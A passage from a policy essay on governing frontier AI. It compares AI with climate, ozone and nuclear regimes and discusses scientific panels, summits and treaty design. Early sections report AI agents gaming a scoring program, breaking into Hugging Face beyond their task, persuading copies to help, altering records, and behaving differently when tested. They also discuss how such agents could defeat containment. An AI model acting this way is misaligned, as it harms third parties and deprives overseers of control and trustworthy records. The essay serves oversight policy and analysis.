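In the last case each barrier has to fail only once, because any agent that finds a way through tells the others. Keeping agents from communicating is therefore a safety measure in its own right. The example is exaggerated, since copies of one model tend to try the same things and fail at the same points. But it shows why OpenAI's advice to use several independent controls is not enough. Someone also has to notice the first breach and stop the work before the agents reach the next barrier.

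Several measures that people want to borrow from older regimes assume that the thing under control is passive:

| Measure | Assumption | How an agent could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed laboratories | Nothing inside studies the walls | It searches for flaws and tells its copies |
| Measuring a sample | The sample gives the same result whoever is watching | It performs worse or behaves better when it recognises a test |
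| Accounts and logs | Only people falsify records | It alters the records it can reach |
| A second reactor or laboratory as backup | The two will not conspire | Copies that should check each other help each other instead |

Other borrowed measures remain useful. Chips, like centrifuges, do not act on their own, so inspectors can still count them, provided they do not rely on a register that an AI agent could edit. Liability, trade penalties and shared benefits still influence companies and governments, whose motives have not changed. The nuclear industry also has some experience with insider threats, because its security rules have to allow for dishonest employees. Rules that require two people for a sensitive step, limit each person's access and keep records where the people they cover cannot alter them may be better models for AI than physical containment in a laboratory. However, these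 rules are usually designed for a few dishonest employees, while a misbehaving AI agent could be running as a thousand copies.

### Were these only badly run tests?

Sceptics can explain the events of 2026 without appealing to agency. In their view, developers gave powerful tools impossible tasks, removed the safeguards and did not watch closely enough. The published evidence gives this view considerable support. OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" and found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the warnings that the company failed to act on. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security consultancy IANS, points to gaps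 in monitoring and governance.

The agents also showed no wish to harm people. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in his summary of the investigation that they seldom seemed to want to deceive humans.

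Ordinary precautions would probably have prevented the attack, as the sceptics argue. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, though it improved those monitors with hindsight. A hundredfold reduction in the failure rate is also valuable, but the July tests launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if the product safeguards cut the rate from one run in 100 to one in 10,000, a batch of that size would still produce several failures.

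The word "misconfigured" fits Anthropic's tests better than OpenAI's. At OpenAI the behaviour first appeared in routine training, on tasks unrelated to hacking, and became more common as training rewarded it. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical and then joined in. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part. Some refused, and a few disrupted the theft of private data, so taking part was not inevitable. A badly configured tool may do damage, but it does not knowingly exceed its instructions, persuade other tools to help and try to falsify the record.

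The investigation's limits affect both sides of the argument. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, focused on a single week, and relied heavily on AI systems to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the dates covered and agreed with METR on seven questions. It could also remove confidential material, though METR says its report notes every removal that mattered to the conclusions. The team did not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions. The motive is also uncertain. The Decoder reports that the goal was to steal test solutions, while METR thinks learning about the scoring mattered more.

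The British results are harder for the sceptics to explain. The institute simulated the targets, so a leaky barrier cannot account for the attacks, and the newer model attacked more than four times as often as the older one. But the institute ran these tests with the filters off, so the figures do not show how often the public version of Astra would attack.

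## Scientific panels and disagreement about the risk

Sceptics and worried researchers studied the same July attack and drew different conclusions. In the 1980s, governments similarly had to decide what to do about climate change while scientists were still arguing about it. Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988 to establish what was known. AI now has two scientific panels, though neither works quite like the IPCC.

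### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Governments and scientists take turns in preparing its assessments:

1. Governments agree on the outline of a report and nominate experts.
2. The IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses the authors.
3. The authors assess the research and write drafts. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second.
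4. Government delegates approve a summary for policymakers line by line, in a meeting with the authors. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report.

For the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications and received about 78,000 comments. The report defines its probability terms, so "likely" means at least a 66% chance and "very likely" means at least 90%.

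Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to dismiss the findings later, because its own delegates accepted every sentence. The first IPCC report came out in 1990, two years before the UN climate convention. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), credits the IPCC with making the negotiations for that convention possible. But approval does not bind governments for long. In October 2018 they approved a summary of the IPCC's report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the US, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report, and in January 2026 the US said it would leave the IPCC.

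The procedure is also slow. A full cycle takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Delegates can weaken a summary too. In 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries by income from a summary on cutting emissions, because some governments feared that others would use the groupings against them in climate talks. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read.

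### The proposal of 2023

In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was running another AI company at the time. Schmidt, formerly of Google, later helped devise the theory of deterrence by sabotage. They thought politicians did not yet understand AI well enough to regulate it. The panel would regularly report which models existed, what they could do, who was using them and how they might develop over the next three years. It would not propose policies. Companies would have a trusted body to report to even before any law required them to report.

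Suleyman and Schmidt proposed an AI panel with the IPCC's task but not its procedure. They wanted computer scientists to run it "rather than political appointees or diplomats", which would make it faster but give governments no part in its findings. Both men had business interests in AI, and a panel without powers would place little burden on the industry. They were still right about the lack of knowledge. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many rich ones, still cannot assess the most capable models for themselves.

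### The two bodies that exist

The table compares that panel with the IPCC and with the International AI Safety Report, which began two years earlier:

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | UK government, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Subject | Climate change, its effects and possible responses | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
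| Authors | Hundreds of scientists for each cycle | More than 100 experts under one chair | 40 members from 37 countries |
| Role of governments | They set the outline, review drafts and approve the summary | They nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | They do not approve the findings |
| Rhythm | Five to seven years | Yearly, with updates in between | Yearly, with short briefs in between |
| Latest main report | March 2023 | February 2026 | July 2026 |

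The UK commissioned the Safety Report at its AI summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and had full editorial control of the first edition. The UK AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Ireland's representative on the advisory panel used the right to dissent from the interim version of the report, finding its tone "excessively negative".

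The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) recounts that its writers had published an update by October because they thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026) highlights the second edition's finding that some models behave differently when they are being tested. It also highlights that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Like the IPCC's reports, the International AI Safety Report does not tell governments which policies to adopt.

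Members of the UN panel serve for three years in a personal capacity. Their preliminary report of 1 July 2026 represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, who chairs the panel with Bengio, called this approach deliberately cautious, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). But the panel stated plainly that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems. Within two weeks of the report, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The next annual report is meant to inform a UN conference in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page.

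States argued about the independence of the UN's AI panel before they created it. Developing countries wanted governments to guide its administration and have more say in nominating members, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Tony Oweke, who represented the developing countries in the talks, gives this account in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The two groups agreed more easily on keeping technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Oweke also points out that the founding resolution does not specify who should write the panel's rules of procedure. All IPCC member states decide on that body's rules together.

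### Should governments approve the findings?

Before the UN panel existed, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could do everything governments would want from it. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped write, but their involvement slows the work and can weaken the wording. Many countries care more about jobs and access to AI than about advanced systems, but a report that covers everything has less room for the hardest questions. Peer-reviewed research is more reliable than company data but often out of date.

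They therefore recommended two processes. The UN would run a broad one over several years, with governments as closely involved as in the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a separate yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, with an organization such as the OECD as host. The two would share experts and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other.

Two versions of the second process now exist, and none of the first. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a report written by scientists alone under the UN might contain less about risk and still fail to win governments over. The first concern has partly come true. The UN panel's report covers seven fields, from farming to child safety, in fewer than 50 pages before the references, whereas the second Safety Report has 220 pages on general-purpose AI. But the panel did not soften its main finding about control. The possible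 failure to win governments over is more worrying, because a government that dislikes the findings can dismiss them as the opinion of 40 individuals.

Velasco and colleagues defend the panel's independence. They compare the IPCC with older and newer bodies, including the UN's scientific committee on radiation, founded in 1955. That committee's scientists, who come from 31 states, assess the effects of radiation, and the IAEA and others use the results to write safety standards. The committee sets no standards itself, which Velasco and colleagues think has protected its credibility for seven decades. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN's digital office, so she is not a neutral judge of the UN's choice. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the model would suit AI, because the science of radiation changes slowly and the committee avoids economic questions.

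Governments may reject a scientific panel's findings even when they oversee its work. Between 2005 and 2008, more than 400 experts assessed the world's farming under government oversight. They criticised industrial agriculture, and the US, Canada and Australia rejected the final assessment. An AI panel whose findings threatened American or Chinese developers could meet the same response, whatever its procedure.

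The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, opposes creating an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, it argues that the IPCC exaggerates the danger of climate change, pressures scientists to conform and lets governments fill author teams with allies. It also fears that an AI panel could grow into an authority that approves models before release.

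Pouget and colleagues note that other critics accuse the IPCC of the opposite bias, saying it plays down climate change for the sake of compromise. The track record of the underlying science is better evidence than either complaint. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of warming published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 14 matched what happened, after correcting for actual emissions.

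The institute's point about conformity is stronger for AI. Bengio leads both the UN panel and the Safety Report, and the panel repeatedly cites the report, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Publishing dissents, as the Safety Report did with Ireland's, is one protection against conformity. The fear about approving models has not come true, since neither body has any power over developers.

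### Different kinds of evidence

Climate scientists agree on the basic physics. Researchers showed in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat. A station in Hawaii has measured its concentration in the atmosphere since 1958, thermometer records go back further, and anyone can download the data. Scientists still disagree about how strongly the climate will respond, but they know which measurements would help settle the question.

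AI researchers have no comparable theory. They can predict fairly well how a larger training run will improve a model's average accuracy, but not which dangerous abilities will appear or when. Forecasters therefore extend past trends, and these move quickly. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. The table applies those rates to different reporting cycles:

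| Time between reports | Growth if the length doubles every seven months | Growth if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | About 3 times | 8 times |
| 6 years | About 1,200 times | About 260,000 times |

Neither trend is likely to hold for six years. But even at the slower rate, an IPCC-style report would describe systems that developers had replaced long before. By contrast, the planet warms by only a little more than a tenth of a degree over six years.

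Scientists also depend more on companies for evidence about AI than for evidence about climate change. They can measure the air without an oil company's permission, but an AI company decides who may study its unreleased models. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. The companies also design many of the tests. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries collect companies' data and remove commercial secrets before passing it to scientists. This would give scientists more access to existing data, but a panel would also need someone to run the tests that companies have not run.

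Some questions about AI resemble those of climate science. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. Economists can investigate that difference with public statistics, and a few more years of data will help. A slow report that governments approve would suit such questions well, but it would be a poor way to assess the risk of losing control of AI, because governments need to act before there is a long record of accidents. The UN panel calls this problem the "evidence dilemma", which is similar to the Collingridge dilemma.

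### How far experts disagree

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050. Together, the two figures imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. Among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting contests, the median answer was 2047.

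Other forecasts give much earlier dates. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw about a 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

The forecasts differ partly because they define their targets differently. The institute's AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical, while Metaculus's "weakly general" AI must pass a much easier set of tests. Clark was predicting something different, and he works for a company that is trying to automate research. The institute also says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even so, a government preparing for 2028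 would need to act now, while one preparing for 2050 could reasonably wait for better evidence.

Forecasts differ more about the danger than about the date. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the same institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The 10% threshold in the race between two developers falls between these estimates, so the two groups would be playing different games.

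The participants discussed their reasons at length, but neither group changed its view much. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best candidates would close only about a twentieth of the gap on average. Their forecasts were closer over a longer period, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within a thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the danger would come. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the study does not show how common each view is, and it took place before the incidents of 2026.

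Experts agree on more than these numbers suggest. The UN panel includes scientists from the US, China and Russia, and its members broadly accept that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. They also agree that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks and that outsiders cannot properly check developers' safety claims. Someone could accept all of this and still think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

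### Acting before the science is settled

Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a precondition for progress on problems such as climate change. The ozone treaties suggest that limited understanding can be enough. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorine from CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Laboratory work supported the chemistry, but nobody knew how much ozone would be lost. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual loss of about 16% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and only 2–4% in 1984.

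States signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer in March 1985, when the danger looked smaller than it had six years earlier. The convention committed them to little beyond research and cooperation. Two months later British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Some researchers blamed chlorine, while others suspected winds or the solar cycle.

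The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol largely set the Antarctic ozone hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. When they finished the treaty on 16 September 1987, research aircraft were still flying over Antarctica to find the cause. Two weeks later, the scientists announced that their first results pointed to chlorine. Governments had already agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and to review the limits regularly as the science improved.

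The negotiators who limited CFCs knew how chlorine could destroy ozone, that its concentration was rising and that CFCs stay in the air for decades, so waiting for proof would have made the damage harder to undo. Waiting could also make harm from AI harder to undo, since nobody can recall model weights once they have spread. But the path from today's AI failures to a catastrophe is much more speculative than the chemistry was. An unnecessary limit on CFCs would also have cost fairly little, whereas an unnecessary halt to frontier AI could delay valuable medicines.

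The ozone case therefore supports early action most clearly when a mistake would do little damage and be easy to reverse. Rules that require developers to keep records, report incidents and give outside evaluators access meet those conditions better than a long halt. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% might accept such rules, which would also give the scientific panels evidence that only the companies now have.

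Better evidence would not force governments to act. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since then.

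## Building an agreement in steps, and how long it takes

Governments responded to the IPCC's first report with a treaty that required very little. In the 1992 climate convention, they agreed to keep greenhouse gases below a dangerous level, report their emissions and meet every year, but left limits on emissions for later. Diplomats call this the framework-then-protocol method. A framework convention sets up the meetings, reports and staff, and a later treaty, often called a protocol, adds the limits.

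States can join a framework before they know what the limits will cost them. By the time they negotiate limits, they have data and a regular place to meet. But nothing obliges them to agree to limits. The Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol came more than five years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement came 23 years after it.

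AI already has a framework convention of sorts. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened it for signature in September 2024, and the US, the UK and the EU signed at once. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limits on frontier models. Its members could add a protocol that limits them, but China took no part in negotiating the convention and would have little reason to accept the protocol.

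### Limits that members can tighten

The cuts governments agreed on in the 1987 Montreal Protocol would only have slowed the build-up of chlorine in the atmosphere. The protocol succeeded because its members could tighten it without negotiating a new treaty. A two-thirds vote is enough to change the limit on any substance already listed, provided it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer members. The new limit binds everyone after six months, even members who voted against it. Only adding a new substance requires an amendment that each state has to ratify. In practice members have decided by consensus, but a state that wants to block a decision knows that the others could outvote it.

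In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their date forward to 1996. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment found that members had phased out almost 99% of the listed substances. It projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Because CFCs trap heat, the protocol also slowed global warming. Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in 2007 that this benefit was five or six times as large as the Kyoto Protocol's whole target.

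A treaty that limited training runs would need a similar way to lower its threshold as methods improve. Even a six-month wait for a new limit to take effect might be too long. If training became ten times as efficient each year, the computing power needed for a given model would fall by about two thirds in that time.

### Targets for some, then pledges from everyone

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. It could come into force only when countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide had ratified it. Because the US did not ratify it, the others had to wait for Russia to do so. The protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments adopted it.

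Assessments of compliance with the Kyoto Protocol differ. In *After Paris*, a Tech Policy Press comparison of AI summits with climate conferences, Perlo (2025) writes that many countries missed their targets. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that participated fully had complied, nine of them by buying credits from elsewhere. Their count excludes Canada, which was emitting far more than its target allowed and withdrew two weeks before the commitment period ended. Much of the total reduction in emissions came from the collapse of Soviet-era industry before the protocol existed.

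In either case, the protocol did little to limit climate change. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012, mostly in countries without targets. A second round of targets, for 2013 to 2020, came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

In the Paris Agreement, governments stopped negotiating each other's emissions targets and let each state set its own. This approach, called pledge and review, binds states only to a procedure. Each state must submit a new pledge every five years, which should go further than the last. Members also compare their combined pledges every five years with the common goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and if possible to 1.5°C. Almost every country joined, and the agreement came into force in less than a year.

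The UN Environment Programme estimated that the world was heading for 3–3.5°C of warming by 2100 when governments adopted the agreement. By 2025 its estimate had fallen to 2.8°C under existing policies, or 2.3–2.5°C if states kept all their pledges. Cheaper solar panels and batteries explain part of the improvement and might have arrived without a treaty. Yearly emissions were still higher in 2025 than in 2015, and about 95% of members missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges.

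Pledge and review brought in nearly every country but allowed them to promise too little. Kyoto had firmer commitments, but from too few countries. The Montreal Protocol secured firm commitments from nearly every country, with the help of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, trade penalties and payments, which would be hard to copy in an AI agreement.

### When the largest member leaves

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the US would leave the Paris Agreement. Members could not give notice in the first three years and then had to wait another year, so the exit took effect only in November 2020. The US rejoined under President Biden 107 days later. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the US left for the second time in January 2026. That month he announced that the US would also leave the 1992 convention.

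Leaving the convention could be harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement. A president can rejoin the Paris Agreement with a letter, as Biden did, but only if the United States belongs to the convention. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin it without another Senate vote, which would require a two-thirds majority.

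No other country followed the US out of the Paris Agreement in 2020. Each state's pledge is independent, so one country's departure doesn't release the others from theirs. The UN Environment Programme estimated that the second US exit would add about 0.1°C of warming. A limit on training frontier models would be much more fragile. If either the US or China left, the other would have a strong reason to leave too, and the remaining members could do little to compensate. A year's notice would at least give them time to react, whereas the NPT's three months could end soon after a forbidden training run finished.

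### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they would study the risks together. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the summits were also meant to give leading companies a place to present and improve their safety plans.

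In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such plans before the next summit and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Several missed the deadline. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause, and nobody had the job of deciding whether the new version still matched what the company had signed in Seoul.

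The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on investment. Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, contrasts the companies' earlier commitments on testing with the hazy goals in the Paris statement. Canada's Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists 58 countries that signed the statement, including China. The US refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The UK also refused, but its reason was that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance. A fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on development and access to AI.

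Governments turned their attention back to AI safety after the summer's incidents. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, cites AI systems' unauthorised access to real computers as one reason to act. Its signatories want mandatory tests before models are released. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain thresholds, which they did not specify (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The US, China, the UK and France were not among the first signatories. By November, 32 states and the European Commission supported the call, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

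The Paris Call for AI Security followed on 9 November. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) names the first signatories as the leaders of six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of their promises. Developers will disclose the known risks of their models, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who pays for large-scale damage, including damage in other countries. Both will strengthen early warning of serious incidents and publish test results, except sensitive ones, in a shared public collection.

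Two weeks later, at the Bridgetown summit in Barbados, Guterres requested a framework that would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot do this alone, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. That help matters because rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures repeated by Head Topics. The framework would not be a treaty, and the organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

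| Meeting or call | Who signed | Main promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To study the risks together | Nobody, though the yearly Safety Report came out of it |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies | To publish safety plans and keep to them | The companies themselves |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, without the US and UK | To make AI trustworthy and widely available | Nobody |
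| Call for Control, September 2026 | 22 leaders at first | To explore an international institution | Nobody |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 countries and 10 companies at first | To share test results and warnings | Nobody yet, though outsiders could read the public collection |
| Bridgetown, November 2026 | A call by the hosts | To develop a framework within a year | Nobody |

The promises have become more specific since 2023, while the great powers have become less involved. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the US Treasury secretary took part in the November meeting in Paris, but that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). In Global News' *Canada joins AI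 safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

The Paris Agreement has no penalties either, but it sets deadlines, and experts from other countries review each state's reports. The signatories of the Paris Call could copy this with little effort. If they agreed on a date for the first test results, everyone could see which companies had published nothing by then.

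### What the climate conferences suggest

Perlo wants governments to go further and start negotiating binding rules. He points out that the first climate conference, in Berlin in 1995, began the talks that led to Kyoto, although he dates a very strong scientific consensus only to 2001. It took 21 yearly conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, which he considers far too weak. He concludes that governments should at least draft a text now, without waiting for agreement about the risks of AI, so that it is ready if severe risks become concrete.

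His account of Kyoto complicates this advice, because he blames the treaty's failure on negotiators who misjudged what American politicians would ratify and who exempted China when the US already saw it as a competitor. A treaty negotiated quickly can therefore fail for the same reasons as one that never gets written. Drafting a text in advance avoids much of this problem, since nobody has to ratify a draft.

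Perlo also notes that a few countries control the most advanced computing, whereas almost every country contributes to climate change. This should make an AI agreement faster to negotiate, because it could start with two governments, the United States and China. But it also means that the 32 states behind the Nordic call cannot replace those two. China prefers to work through the UN and has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*). President Trump told the UN in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

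### From the first alarm to the rules

| Alarm | What followed | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | IAEA, July 1957 | 12 years |
| | NPT in force, March 1970 | Over 24 years |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on notifying accidents, September 1986 | 5 months |
| IPCC, 1988 | Climate convention, 1992 | 4 years |
| | Paris Agreement, 2015 | 27 years |
| SARS, March 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations, May 2005 | 2 years |
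| COVID-19, January 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, May 2025 | 5 years |

Some of these intervals understate how long governments took. The revised health regulations did not come into force until 2007, and states still cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement. The starting dates are also debatable. American scientists warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, and counting from then would add 23 years to the climate figures.

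AI has changed greatly in much less time. METR measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When governments met at Bletchley, the leading model was GPT-4, with a horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached 12 hours. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though an earlier set of tasks had given 109 days.

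These numbers are imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. The horizon doubled at least six times in the 35 months between the two models' releases if the true figure was 5 hours, and almost ten times if it was 66. That is one doubling about every three and a half to six months, ignoring any error in the figure for GPT-4.

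The horizon's meaning for ordinary work is less clear. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Nearly all of these tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic checks for success. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than experienced employees. METR also found that models did worse on messier tasks, and says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate every job.

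*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that the chart badly misleads people. It cites data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research, and that at OpenAI the length of those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR, however, investigated Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributed most of the gain to AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic removed some of the key findings before publication. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter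 for such research were also becoming harder to measure.

Naam's objection is strong for jobs and research, where much of the work is messy. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which resemble METR's tasks because an attacker can easily tell whether a break-in has worked. Governments should plan for AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks to grow at close to METR's trend. In the 26 months from the SARS alert to the revised health regulations, an ability that doubles every seven months would grow about 13-fold, and one that doubles every 89 days would grow nearly 500-fold.

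### Whether a disaster brings rules

Anthony Aguirre, head of the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, asked in September how many people had to get hurt before governments did their job. Olson recalls that thousands died in cars before seat belts became compulsory, and many people assume that governments will likewise regulate AI once something terrible has happened.

Worse disasters have not consistently led to faster rules. SARS killed fewer than 800 people and led to new regulations within about two years. COVID-19 killed roughly 15 million in its first two years, by the WHO's estimate, and the main agreement that followed is still incomplete. After the even deadlier influenza of 1918–20, governments revised their sanitary convention in 1926 but did not add influenza to it. Hiroshima showed what the bomb could do, yet the talks on international control failed within 18 months.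 By the time the NPT came into force, five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

A better predictor of how long an agreement takes is whether somebody had already prepared a text. WHO members had asked for a revision of the health regulations in 1995, and it was still unfinished eight years later, when SARS made it urgent. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting radiation accidents in 1985, a year before Chernobyl. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US, the UK and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks in July 1963 to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, partly because a British and American draft already existed. By contrast, no draft of the Pandemic Agreement existed when COVID-19 began.

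The quick agreements were also easier in other ways. The accident convention required governments to do little more than notify other countries of an accident, and only three governments had to agree on the test ban. The Pandemic Agreement deals with vaccines and money, which rich and poor countries had just quarrelled over. There are too few cases to tell how much each of these causes mattered. But the cases all support Perlo's advice to have a draft ready, and they suggest keeping the first draft narrow.

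The missile crisis is the closest of these cases to the AI incidents of 2026, because it frightened governments without killing many people. The incidents have had some effect. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes a week at the UN in September when the scientific panel called current safeguards "unravelling" and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. During that session, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017. The White House accord, the channel between Washington and Beijing, and Australia's plans for a law also followed within months of the attack on Hugging Face.

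None of these steps gives any government a new duty under international law, and only Australia's is on its way to becoming national law. The incidents also didn't start all of them. The Paris meeting continued talks from the G7 summit of 17 June, before the attack. States had a treaty five months after Chernobyl, but almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face they have declarations. The OECD's common format for reporting incidents could be the start of a similar treaty.

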